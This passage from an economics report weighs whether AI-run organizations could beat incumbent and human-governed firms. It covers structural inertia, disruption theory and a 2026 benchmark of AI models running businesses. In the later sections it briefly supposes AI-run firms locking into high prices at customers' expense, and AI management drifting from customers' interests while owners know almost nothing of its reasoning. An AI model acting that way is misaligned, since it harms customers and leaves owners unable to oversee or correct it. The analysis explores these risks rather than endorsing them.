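Organizations don't change at random. Successful firms expand, and struggling ones replace their leaders. Researchers who compare firms that changed with firms that didn't may therefore mistake a cause of the change for an effect.

Two invented firms are each observed for ten years. Firm A grows by 8% a year for five years, moves to larger premises, and then grows by 6% a year because the move was disruptive. Firm B never moves and never grows. The move lowered Firm A's growth by two percentage points, but a simple comparison suggests that moving adds 3.3 points, because average growth is 6% in the years after a move and 2.7% in all the other years.

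Beck and colleagues recommend fixed-effects models, which avoid this mistake by comparing each firm with itself. They write the growth of firm *i* in year *t* as

*g*ᵢₜ = *βx*ᵢₜ + *δ*·ageᵢₜ + *α*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ,

where *x* is 0 before the change and 1 after it, *β* is the effect of the change, and *ε* is random variation. The term *α* is a constant for each firm. It absorbs every lasting difference between firms, including those that nobody measured, such as a talented founder or a good location.

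They applied the model to about 1,400 small businesses registered in and around Munich in 1985 and 1986. In interviews, the founders reported how many people they had employed each year and when they had made various changes. In the ordinary model, moving, enlarging the premises, raising equity and changing the legal form all appeared to increase yearly growth, by between 0.05 and 0.10 on a logarithmic scale. With fixed effects, all four estimates fell to between −0.02 and zero, and none was statistically significant. Replacing the chief executive had no apparent effect in the ordinary model, but with fixed effects the estimate was −0.107, or growth about ten percentage points lower.

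Beck and colleagues read this as support for Hannan and Freeman, since the four harmless changes are peripheral and the harmful one is core. The result for chief executives is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of these businesses started with fewer than ten people, so replacing the chief executive often meant losing the founder. A fixed effect also removes only lasting differences between firms, so it can't separate the effect of replacing a chief executive from that of a sudden crisis at the same time.

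The critique's method also can't be applied directly to studies of survival, because a fixed-effects model needs repeated observations of the outcome in the same firm, and a firm fails only once. In the usual survival analysis of the Munich data, all five changes, including replacing the chief executive, appeared to lower the risk of failure. Beck and colleagues consider those estimates very probably biased but have no corrected ones. The direction of the bias depends on the type of change, since an ordinary model hides the harm of changes made mostly by strong firms and can show harm that isn't there when mostly weak firms make them. The estimate of the extra danger to the Finnish newspapers could therefore be too high or too low.

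Momentum is open to a similar objection. If some organizations tend to change more often than others, they will make up most of those with many past changes, and past changes will seem to cause new ones. Among the airlines, each kind of change made further changes of the same kind more likely, with coefficients between 2.1 and 4.6. Beck and colleagues tested for momentum in the personnel rules of a German bank, in the quality rules of a manufacturer, and in how often Viennese newspapers between the wars changed their printer or their number of weekly issues. Ordinary models gave positive estimates in all four cases, two of them significant, but with fixed effects all four became clearly negative, from −0.8 to −4.7. Beck and colleagues conclude that organizations improve a feature each time they change it, so it needs less changing later.

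But the method itself biases these estimates downward. If a newspaper changed its printer exactly once, that change came in a month with no earlier changes, and every later month had an earlier change but no new one. In a model that compares the newspaper only with itself, past changes will therefore appear to prevent new ones, even if the timing was random. The bias is milder for newspapers and rules that changed several times. So it is still unsettled whether organizations build up momentum. If they do, a lender that delegated one class of decisions to AI would become more likely to delegate a second.

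### Age and speed

Hannan and Freeman expected organizations to become more rigid as they age, but studies that count changes have produced mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey found that, after accounting for past changes, older airlines were less likely than younger ones to cut back to one product or to buy into other businesses. But they also cite two Toronto studies, of 389 voluntary organizations and 756 day care centers, in which the chance of core change rose with age. They point out that both kinds of organization were fairly new, while some of the airlines dated from the 1920s. Beck and colleagues' fixed-effects models also show older newspapers and older rules changing more often, but the flaw that lowers the models' estimates of momentum can raise their estimates of the effect of age.

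Size had little effect on whether the airlines changed, although Hannan and Freeman had also expected it to increase resistance. Larger airlines were less likely to add products but no less likely to make the other three changes. They were also less likely to fail.

Counting changes treats a small adjustment and a complete overhaul alike. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* instead uses patents' citations of earlier patents to build a kind of map, gives every firm a position on it, and measures how fast the firm moves. Older firms moved more slowly. This is better evidence for this report's question than the airline data because it measures the speed of change, not only whether a change occurred. But it covers only firms that patent, and only their technology. A firm could explore new technology slowly while reorganizing its management quickly, or the reverse.

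If organizations change more slowly as they age, human-governed ones would be at some disadvantage against AI-run start-ups, since most large employers are old. The size of the disadvantage depends on how fast the market changes. Old firms have often had years to respond to a new technology, and have sometimes bought or copied what they could not invent.

### Changing the technology and keeping the authority

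One of the theory's two main predictions, that changing the core is dangerous, has held up only in a weaker form. Such a change can be dangerous for a time, probably more so when it is large and slow. But the studies don't show that it generally shortens an organization's life, and in principle it can lengthen it when the old business is failing. Hannan and Freeman argued that in a very uncertain world, attempts to adapt are essentially random in their value. That may be true of the first firms to try something, but later firms can see which experiments worked. A lender that had watched AI-run competitors for two years, for example, would have some evidence to guide its own changes.

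Inertia also affects the two responses to AI differently. A lender that adopts AI but leaves its credit committee in charge changes only its technology, whereas conversion also changes its authority structure. If more significant changes do more harm, as Hannan and colleagues derive, conversion should be more dangerous at first. It would be worthwhile only if human authority became a serious handicap later. That handicap is the content effect assumed in the competitive argument.

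The historical tests don't show how much more dangerous conversion would be. Kelly and Amburgey studied only market strategy and called for research on goals, authority and technology. The studies that did cover authority involved new leaders, sponsors or structures, and people remained in charge in all of them.

Conversion can also happen gradually, and Kelly and Amburgey advise managers that a series of small steps may work better than one major shift. A lender could raise the limit for automatic approval from $50,000 to $100,000 one year and to $250,000 the next, and let the committee meet less often. No single step would disrupt much or alarm the staff, so inertia would do little to slow the change. But the lender might need years to rebuild its loan department around AI in a way that let people still overrule the AI.

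## How established firms have responded to new technologies

Incumbents, the firms already in a market when a new technology or rival arrives, have sometimes mastered a very difficult technology and then collapsed when a simpler one arrived. Structural inertia alone can't explain this, since the firm was presumably about as rigid both times. Researchers have looked for explanations in what a firm's customers want, which of its skills still matter, how it combines familiar parts, and how much it already earns from the old product.

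### Customers who don't want the new product

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) draws on the specifications of every disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, only IBM's operation had avoided failure or takeover by 1995, and 109 of the 129 firms that entered later also failed. Yet incumbents led the industry in every technology that gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, however hard it was to develop. Christensen calls these technologies sustaining. For one of them, a new type of read-write head, IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million. These findings contradicted Christensen's initial hypothesis that firms had failed because the technology moved too fast for them.

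Established disk-drive makers failed with smaller drives, even though these were technically simple. In 1981, a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost $200 per megabyte, while an 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and cost $50 per megabyte. Minicomputer makers, who bought the 8-inch drives, had no use for the smaller ones. But a 5.25-inch drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the first desktop computers. Christensen calls a technology disruptive when, like this drive, it is worse by the standards of existing customers but appeals to people outside the main market.

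Such a product becomes dangerous when it improves faster than the main market's needs grow. If it starts with a fraction *f* of the performance that the main market needs, improves by a rate *u* each year, and faces needs that grow by a rate *v*, it catches up after

ln(1/*f*) / ln[(1 + *u*)/(1 + *v*)] years.

In 1980, the largest 5.25-inch drives held 10 megabytes, and minicomputer makers wanted at least 40. The drives' capacity then grew by about 50% a year, while the minimum that minicomputer makers wanted grew by about 25%. At those rates, the drives would take about 7.6 years to meet that minimum.

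Established disk drive makers had years of warning about smaller drives, but many made little use of it. Two-thirds of the companies making 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest did so about two years late. All of the 14-inch makers eventually left the industry. Seagate had working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985, but executives canceled the program because Seagate's desktop customers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes and the prototypes offered only 20. By the time Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth.

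The 2.5-inch drive is consistent with this explanation. A start-up, Prairietek, announced it first, but this time the laptop makers who already bought 3.5-inch drives from Conner Peripherals wanted the smaller size. Conner had 95% of the 2.5-inch market by the end of 1990, and Prairietek went bankrupt the next year.

The same technology can be sustaining for one firm and disruptive for another. Danneels cites Christensen's example of the internet, which helped catalog retailers and discount brokers but threatened department stores and full-service brokers. For a lender, AI that answers existing borrowers faster is sustaining. AI that makes very small loans profitable could be disruptive, because a newcomer could start with borrowers the lender turns away and move up to larger loans as its system improves.

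### Skills that lose their value and parts that fit together differently

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers, and argued that a new technology's effect on established firms depends on what it does to their skills. A competence-enhancing technology builds on what firms already know, as larger jet aircraft did for airlines. A competence-destroying one makes much of that knowledge useless. When rotary kilns arrived, for example, cement makers who understood vertical kilns had to learn a different craft. Tushman and Anderson found that newcomers usually introduced the competence-destroying technologies and established firms the competence-enhancing ones. In a follow-up, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, they predicted the same split for the standard design that an industry eventually settles on.

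The distinction is easier to apply in hindsight. Most technologies make some skills obsolete and others more valuable, and one that ruined the incumbents is likely to look competence-destroying afterward.

An established firm can also fail even when its engineers keep all their skills. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer circuit patterns through a mask onto silicon wafers. Several times, a new generation of machines used familiar components but linked them differently, and the leading firm lost its position. Kasper Instruments led the market in aligners that pressed the mask against the wafer. The next generation held the two slightly apart during exposure, so the accuracy of the part that set the gap now affected how well everything else worked. Kasper treated the new machine as a slight modification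 of the old one. Its engineers examined a successful Canon aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own.

Henderson and Clark use the term "architectural innovation" for a change in how a product's parts interact that leaves the parts themselves largely the same. Firms divide their engineers into teams that match the parts of the product, and the teams learn which colleagues to consult and which information to ignore. This knowledge of how the parts interact is built into habits and seldom written down, so firms find it hard to notice when it goes out of date. A lender could have the same problem if its loan officers spotted fraud while chatting with applicants, though no job description mentioned it. Having AI process the applications would leave the form, the credit score and the loan unchanged, but it would remove the fraud check.

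### Protecting profits from the old product

Even an incumbent with the right customers and skills may have a financial reason to wait. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from an old product, and a new product would cost $8 million a year to develop and sell. Before that cost, adding the new product would raise the company's profit to only $15 million, because some of the new sales would replace old ones. Economists call this cannibalization. A newcomer with no old product would earn $12 million before the same cost. The newcomer would therefore gain $4 million a year by going ahead, while the incumbent would lose $3 million.

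The calculation changes if the incumbent can keep the newcomer out by moving first. If a newcomer would cut the incumbent's profit to $4 million, the incumbent would do better to launch the new product itself and keep $7 million ($15 million less the $8 million cost). This motive, called preemption, works against the reluctance to cannibalize existing sales. Developing the new product may also cost an incumbent more or less than it would cost a newcomer.

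In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) reports that across five generations of disk drives, only about half of incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. To separate the forces described above, Igami built a model of the industry's move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, then removed one force at a time. The model estimates demand, production costs and the cost of adopting the new drive, and in it firms anticipate their rivals' decisions. The gap in the table is the difference between the percentages of newcomers and incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period from 1981 to 1998.

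| Simulation | Average adoption gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All forces present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalization | 5.3 |
| No preemption | 16.5 |
| Equal adoption costs for incumbents and newcomers | 51.7 |

Removing cannibalization cuts the innovation gap between incumbents and entrants by about half. In the version published in 2017, Igami attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalization. The contributions don't add up to 100% because preemption and the incumbents' lower costs narrowed the gap. Without preemption, it would have been 59% larger.

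The incumbents' cost advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Igami's draft puts their adoption cost at 1.99 and the newcomers' at 4.60, but the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the business. A firm that left could recover 4.00 by selling its assets, and if that amount is treated as the price of entry, only 0.60 remains for the innovation. Newcomers may therefore have been better at innovating. Igami also could not calculate standard errors for these costs. The study does show that an incumbent can adopt a technology late because waiting is more profitable, and not only because the firm is slow.

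Fear of cannibalizing existing sales would probably delay firms' adoption of AI in management less than it delayed their adoption of small disk drives. A lender that automates its decisions still sells the same loans, and it keeps whatever it saves on salaries. It would lose existing profits mainly if AI forced it to lower its interest rates. The managers who have to approve the change may still resist it because their jobs are at stake.

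### How often incumbents fail

These mechanisms explain failures that researchers often chose because they were striking. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory on 77 cases from two of his own books. They asked at least one expert on each case whether it fitted four elements of the theory, and didn't mention disruption until the end to avoid influencing the answers.

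| Element of the theory | Cases with it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements outran what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven of the 77 cases had all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, about four or five cases would have all four by chance (77 × 53/77 × 17/77 × 47/77 × 48/77 ≈ 4.5), so the elements hardly form the distinctive pattern that the theory describes. This test is strict, because requiring all four elements gives great weight to the rarest one, and Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that it relies on a very literal view of the theory. A single expert could also be wrong about a case. But incumbents avoided floundering in 38% of the examples that Christensen had picked to illustrate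 disruption, and they presumably do better in cases that nobody would choose as illustrations.

Many of the failures also had causes other than managers' neglect. In 30 cases, the experts doubted that incumbents could have responded. American law schools, for instance, risked their accreditation if they taught too many hours online. In at least 40% of cases, new conditions favored large scale and left room for only a few firms. In at least 30%, so many newcomers tried different business models that some were bound to find a better one.

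Start-ups could take over a market without being more capable on average than incumbents, simply because there are more of them. Suppose every firm, old or new, has a 1% chance of finding the winning model. The chance that at least one firm finds it is 18% among 20 incumbents (1 − 0.99^20) and almost 100% among 1,000 start-ups. AI will probably increase the number of start-ups by making it cheaper to start a company.

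King and Baatartogtokh also point out that giving up a market can be sensible. Fujifilm survived the end of photographic film mainly by using its chemistry skills to make coatings and cosmetics, while its digital cameras barely covered their costs. Banks might likewise leave small-business lending to AI-run rivals and prosper elsewhere, in which case human-governed organizations would have lost that market without any of them failing.

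A broader count also shows that established firms can innovate. In a 2000 study, Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis examined 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Newcomers introduced most of those that appeared before the Second World War, but established firms introduced most of the later ones, possibly because large companies had by then built research laboratories. The study did not measure which firms survived the innovations.

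Incumbents can survive even when their new products are worse than newcomers' products. Mary Tripsas's 1997 history of typesetting machines covers 1886 to 1990, when the technology changed from casting letters in hot metal to photographic and then digital methods. The established makers' first machines of each new kind were often worse than newcomers' machines. But customers wanted typefaces that the established makers owned, and they relied on those makers' sales and service networks. These complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the technology to profit from it, gave incumbents time to improve their machines.

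Established banks have similar protection. An AI-run start-up may judge borrowers better, but it still needs a license, cheap deposits and people willing to trust it. This protection lasts only while these assets remain scarce, just as owning typefaces would have helped little if customers could have got the same ones anywhere.

### Money without new habits

Managers who recognize a threat can still respond badly. Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of how American newspapers reacted to the internet distinguishes between a failure to invest and a failure to change how people work. When executives saw the internet as a serious threat to the printed paper, they quickly found money for online work. But they also centralized decisions, cut back on experiments and relied on what they already knew. As a result, their websites often reproduced the newspaper. Newspapers that set up a separate online business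 and brought in outsiders were more likely to see the internet as an opportunity and to try products that print couldn't offer.

Gilbert's sample was small, and the newspapers that created separate units may have been more adaptable to begin with. Christensen also recommends semi-autonomous units for unfamiliar technologies. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later critique that uses Kodak as an example, considers this advice unreliable because it ignores differences in firms' capabilities and whether the new market is worth winning.

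Sudden shocks can make change worthwhile, but they are hard to plan for. In *Organizational Environments in Flux*, Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001) studied California hospitals and savings and loan associations after major regulatory changes in the early 1980s. Organizations in both industries moved into new lines of business and replaced chief executives, and the timing of new appointments affected how well they performed afterward. Haveman and colleagues warn that firms misjudge even changes they have long expected. Two participants in the breakup of the telephone company AT&T wrote in 1983 that AT&T had won by keeping the best businesses. Two years later, after state regulators had intervened, they concluded that the regional companies split off from AT&T would do better.

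A lender's board could make the newspapers' mistake by spending heavily on a chatbot that asks applicants the same questions as the old form. Judging the lender by its AI spending would then greatly overstate how much it had adapted.

### When new technologies favor young firms

Most of this evidence comes from one industry at a time. In *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?*, Crouzet, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern across the US economy. They compiled 10,876 inventions of the 20th century from Wikipedia and used a language model with web search to judge whether the company most successful in first bringing each one to market was less than ten years old. Older firms' share of these inventions was roughly in line with their share of employment, about 80%.

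These classifications are rough, and the language model could not classify some cases. They also depend heavily on the age cutoff between young and old firms. Crouzet and colleagues list cloud computing among the successes of established companies, but Amazon started in 1994 and launched its cloud service in 2002, so it would count as a young firm under their ten-year rule.

Their other examples suggest that age matters less when a new product resembles what a firm already makes. DuPont was more than a century old when it made nylon, which resembled the rayon it already produced. Cars, aircraft and software came mostly from new companies, and needed ways of working that older firms didn't have. Software teams, for instance, experiment freely because they can correct mistakes later, while hardware teams try to prevent every error.

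Crouzet and colleagues turn this idea into a model in which a firm with an old business tries to start a new one. The two businesses share departments such as IT and personnel, so they can't avoid each other. They disagree about how to solve a problem with probability Δ, which is higher when their styles of work differ more. After each disagreement, the new business's managers have to justify their solution against the firm's existing rules. The time this takes, γ, is greater in older firms because they have accumulated more rules. The new business's productivity is then multiplied by

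1 − γΔ.

With invented γ values of 0.2 for a young firm and 0.8 for an old one, the young firm keeps 99% of its productivity and the old one 96% if the styles barely differ (Δ = 0.05). If Δ is 0.5, they keep 90% and 60%. Reviews by employees of listed companies support the assumption that γ is higher in older firms. Employees at older firms more often mentioned rules and complained about time-wasting meetings.

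To test the model, the researchers needed a measure of how much a technology changes the way an industry works. The US Department of Labor scores occupations on 16 characteristics, including attention to detail, cooperation and innovation. Crouzet and colleagues averaged these scores over all the workers in an industry to obtain its workstyle, a list of 16 numbers. Next, they used the text of new patents to predict which occupations would grow or shrink over five years. Employment tends to fall when patents resemble an occupation's routine tasks and to rise when they resemble its other tasks. The predicted workforce gives a second list of 16 numbers, and the change in workstyle is the distance between the two:

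√Σ(predicted score − current score)².

An industry can have thousands of new patents but only a small change in workstyle if those patents barely change its mix of occupations.

Crouzet and colleagues compared this measure with three sets of data from 2003 onward. The first was venture capital, which mostly funds young companies. When the predicted change in workstyle was one standard deviation larger, venture investment in the industry was roughly a third higher. The total number of patents did not clearly predict investment, but a larger number of breakthrough patents did predict more of it, which is an exception to the paper's main conclusion.

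The second set covered listed companies. The table shows what the paper's basic estimates imply for a young and an old company if the change in workstyle were one standard deviation larger.

| Outcome | Company aged 5 | Company aged 50 | Age at which the effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of market value to book value | +0.21 | −0.13 | 20 |
| Sales growth over five years | +2.0 points | −2.6 points | 13 |
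| Employment growth over five years | +2.1 points | −2.0 points | 16 |

The third set was census data on firms up to 25 years old, including those that never list on a stock exchange. Among these firms, the same increase in workstyle change was associated with 3.5 points more employment growth over five years for those aged 1 to 5, but only 1.1 points more for those aged 16 to 20. The number of patents did not significantly change the gap between young and old firms in either the census data or the data on listed companies. Among listed companies, neither size nor access to finance explained the effect of age.

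The pattern is consistent, but the effects are small. A difference of 4.6 points in sales growth over five years is less than one point a year, which would shift a market toward young firms without driving out the old ones. AI might change workstyles much more than the patents of 2003 to 2019 did, but nobody knows whether the effect would grow in proportion. The study also excludes finance, so it doesn't cover lenders.

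Other recent work also finds that young firms organize themselves differently and choose newer technologies. *Younger Firms and CEOs Allow More Work from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees work from home almost twice as often at firms founded after 2015 as at those founded before 1990, although old firms can buy the same laptops and video software. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) argue that firms build expertise in technologies they have already developed, which leaves emerging ones to young firms. They also show that tight credit especially hurts investment in new technologies, so a financial crisis could give incumbents extra time.

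### AI as an assistant and AI as a manager

AI that helps people do their existing jobs resembles the technologies that incumbents have usually handled well. If a lender's AI summarizes applications, borrowers get faster answers, loan officers' judgment remains valuable, and the departments work together much as before. The lender can buy the software and use it alongside its existing license, deposits and customer records. Incumbents would be in danger mainly if newcomers used the same AI to reach customers the incumbents neglect.

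AI that replaces management is closer to the technologies that incumbents struggled with. It makes experience in supervising staff less valuable, changes who needs to share information with whom, and removes whole layers of jobs. A 2026 study by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, summarized in Buteau's *The Rise of the AI Native Firm*, found that start-ups built around AI had 25% fewer employees and flatter structures. According to Forte Group's *Why Tools Alone Do Not Make a Firm AI-Native*, the study compared them with other start-ups in the same industry and cohort, and the difference in hierarchy was about half a level of seniority. An old bank that wanted such a structure would have to dismantle departments that a start-up never had.

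But a flat company run by human founders is still human-governed. The historical advantage belongs to new firms, whoever runs them, and people can start them too. If human-governed start-ups used AI as effectively as AI-run ones, old banks might disappear while people kept control of lending. The competitive argument holds only if AI-run organizations would beat these start-ups as well as the old banks, and past contests between firms run by people can't show whether they would.

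An old bank's license and deposits help it survive, but they would not keep people in charge, since they would protect the bank just as well if AI made all the decisions. The usual advice to incumbents is to free the new business from the old one's rules, and following it could even speed up the shift to AI control. For a disk-drive maker, this meant letting the new business sell small drives to unfamiliar customers, but the rules that slow down a bank's AI lending unit may include the requirement that a person approve large loans and the applicant's right to appeal to a person.

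## What AI-run organizations could do better, and how they have performed

To beat human-governed start-ups as well as old firms, AI-run organizations would need advantages that a human-governed firm can't get by buying software. Several writers have suggested what these advantages might be. During 2026, a few small companies let AI systems run real shops, websites and apps, and most of these businesses lost money.

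### Copying, merging and scaling

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a company in which AI systems hold every job, including the top one. He assumes these systems can do almost anything a person can, but argues that their advantages come from being software rather than from being smarter than people. The essay is speculative, and Patel is only "25% sure" that it is roughly right.

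The simplest advantage of an AI-run organization is that it can copy its AI workers. A lender could run a thousand copies of its best loan officer, or copy a whole team whose members work well together. Copying also spreads the cost of training. If it cost $10 million to train an AI specialist in small-business lending, the training would cost $1 million per copy for ten copies and $1,000 per copy for 10,000.

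Patel expects copying to change management even more than ordinary work. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every product and answer every customer. Patel thinks the copies would share one aim, so the company would avoid the principal-agent problem, in which people hired to act for someone else pursue their own interests.

Merging would bring what the copies learn back to a central AI. A human chief executive learns about a company from meetings and filtered reports, while a central AI could collect summaries from its copies, exchange internal representations with them, or edit its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It could also train smaller, cheaper models to imitate it at particular jobs, a technique called distillation. In Imas and colleagues' economic model, communication this smooth would push the coordination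 score toward 1, where the limit on a firm's size disappears.

An AI-run company could also use more computing power for more important decisions. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive, which could simulate how regulators and rivals would respond to a thousand different strategies.

Human-governed firms can get some of these benefits too. A bank can rent a thousand copies of an AI loan officer from a software company that spreads the training cost over all its customers. Patel expects that once labor is easy to copy, a company's advantage will come from its data and specialized knowledge, and an old bank already owns decades of repayment records.

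Human authority puts an organization at a disadvantage mainly when decisions have to wait for a person. Suppose a lender's AI decides 40,000 applications a month and people review 1% of them, at 15 minutes each. That takes 100 hours, less than one full-time job. Reviewing all of them would take 10,000 hours, or about 60 full-time jobs. The lender could therefore keep people in charge with little loss of speed by having them set policy and check samples, but it would lose most of its speed if they had to approve every application.

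### Why companies don't evolve

Patel's boldest claim is that AI-run companies could evolve. He draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Evolution needs entities that vary, face selection and replicate. Companies vary widely in efficiency, and the worst go bankrupt, but companies can't replicate because they consist of people. A division that splits off from a great company may have nothing of what made its parent great. Branwen suggests that a company may not even reproduce itself over time, which would help explain why companies become sluggish with age.

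Yudkowsky, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, makes a similar argument with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

Relative fitness is the number of descendants an organization leaves, divided by the average. If careful lenders leave more descendants than careless ones, the covariance is positive and lenders become more careful on average. But this simple form of the equation assumes that descendants inherit the characteristic. If each new company keeps half of its parent's advantage, the fourth generation has only 6% of the original advantage (0.5^4). If each keeps 99.9%, the hundredth generation still has 90%.

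Yudkowsky argues that although bankruptcy weeds out incompetent companies, later founders don't automatically inherit the survivors' strengths, so improvements don't build up over many generations as they do in living things. People design most of a company's complicated features, and bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work.

Some companies do replicate to a degree. When a retail chain opens a branch, it can reuse the layout, suppliers and software of its other branches, but only an AI-run chain could also copy a gifted store manager.

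But exact copying doesn't produce evolution by itself. Yudkowsky's conditions also include substantial variation, frequent replacement of much of the population, and many repetitions. An AI-run lender would have to create the variation deliberately, for instance by giving 100 copies different lending policies. Bankruptcy is also slow. It takes about a decade for half of listed North American companies to disappear. The lender could go much faster by testing the 100 policies itself and copying the best one, but the selection would then depend on its own measure of success, which could be wrong.

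### Reliability without habit

Copying could also weaken the argument for structural inertia. Organizations usually achieve reliability through fixed routines, and people who have built careers on those routines resist changing them. An AI-run lender could be reliable without depending on people who have a stake in the old routines. Every copy of its AI would apply the same lending policy, and all of them would switch overnight when the policy changed. The lender could first test the new policy on last year's applications, then on 1% of this month's, and restore the old one if too many borrowers stopped paying.

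This would shorten the disruption that makes change dangerous. In the earlier example, lenders that reorganized needed nine years to catch up with those that stayed the same, because the disruption lasted three years. If it lasted three months, they would catch up after nine months. An AI-run organization could then make changes that would be reckless for a human-governed one, and the trade-off between reliability and change would weaken.

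It would probably not disappear, because borrowers, auditors and the banks that fund the lender have to adjust to each change, and so does any software connected to the lender's own. A company accumulates these ties as it ages, whether people or AI run it. A new AI model may also behave differently in cases nobody tested, so a lender that upgraded often could lose some of the reliability that copying gave it.

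### Errors that every copy shares

Copies of an AI share blind spots as well as skills. Suppose a new kind of loan fraud has a 10% chance of fooling any one officer. If five officers judge independently, the chance that it fools all of them is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If five copies of the same AI examine the same application in the same way, the chance is still 10%. Real officers share training and checklists, so their errors aren't fully independent. An AI-run lender could reduce the risk by using models from several suppliers, but these would not combine what they learn as easily as copies would.

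A company also has to notice its errors before it can fix them. Branwen describes two kinds of learning, one inside the other. People and software in the company plan quickly, using whatever measures they have, while profit or bankruptcy slowly shows whether those plans worked in the market. This market feedback is hard to bias, but it contains very little information, because a bankrupt company has made millions of decisions and nobody can tell which of them caused it to fail.

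Patel agrees that a company that grows too large risks optimizing for something other than what customers want, and also expects AI-run companies to make for themselves much of what companies now buy from one another, which would leave them with fewer outside prices to check their plans against.

Shareholders could in principle notice such drift, but in Patel's company they would know "roughly nothing" of what the AI knows. Copying would remove the principal-agent problem from the workforce, but a worse one would arise between the owners and the AI. Investors who can't judge a company's management might also demand a higher return, which would offset part of its cost advantage.

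### Lock-in when every rival delegates its strategy

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, works out mathematically what happens if every firm in a market lets its own AI choose its business model. Each AI starts with a fixed list of business models, perhaps trillions of them, and a set of theories about what each would earn. In every period, it chooses the business model with the highest predicted profit over a limited horizon, observes the result, and updates its theories. It never learns what the other business models would have earned.

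The paper proves that such a market eventually settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. Each AI predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and chooses what is best according to its predictions. But its predictions about business models it has never tried can stay wrong forever, because no experience contradicts them. Firms may keep launching products, but they stop trying new business models long before they have tried them all.

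In the paper's worked example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their combined output. Each AI can produce 22.5 units (half of what a monopolist would make), 30 units (the standard outcome for two competing firms) or 45 units (which leaves no profit if both choose it). Random errors distort the observed price 10% of the time.

| Output per firm | Profit the AI expects at the start | Usual profit if the rival makes 22.5 |
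|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 778 | 1,125 |
| 45 | 534 | 1,013 |

Both AIs choose 22.5 units, earn more than they expected, and never try another quantity. Either could earn more by switching to 30, at least until its rival responded, but it still expects to earn 778 from that choice.

The firms profit from this lock-in. If both made 30 units, each would earn only 900, and customers would pay 40 instead of 55. AI-run firms could therefore keep prices and profits high at their customers' expense. That would also create an opening for a newcomer with a cheaper product or an idea that no existing firm is considering. According to the paper, new business models are likely to come mainly from such entrants.

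A human manager in the paper can restart the search by adding a new business model to the AI's list. The manager gains by trying if

*ηδ*ᵈ(2*ω* − 1)*s*/(1 − *δ*) > *K* + *φ* + *η*(1 − *δ*ᵈ)*V*.

Here *η* is the chance of finding a better model, *s* is the amount it would save each year, and *ω* is the chance that the market then becomes calm and profitable again instead of entering a price war. A dollar next year is worth *δ* dollars today, the market takes *d* years to settle again, the search costs *K*, and disruption or retaliation costs *φ*. *V* is the value of carrying on as before.

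With invented values of *η* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.9, *d* = 2, *ω* = 0.75, *s* = $2 million, *K* = $1 million and *φ* = 0, the left side is about $4.1 million. The right side is $2.9 million for a firm worth $20 million and $5.8 million for one worth $50 million, so only the less valuable firm searches. The formula somewhat exaggerates the reluctance to search, because it assumes that a firm that finds a better model earns nothing while the market resettles, but owners still have less reason to interfere when their AI performs better.

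The paper assumes but doesn't prove that only people can extend the list. It argues that current AI systems can't sense that their own options are incomplete, but leaves open whether this will last. It also cites earlier research in which human managers became stuck in the same way by learning only from what they had already tried. The result therefore doesn't show that human-governed firms would be more inventive, though it does undermine the idea that an AI with excellent forecasts must have found the best strategy.

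### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published by a San Francisco startup in December 2026, directly tested AI management. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on Andon Labs' platform for autonomous companies. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email, and the ability to take payments and create more agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product or service that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

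All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

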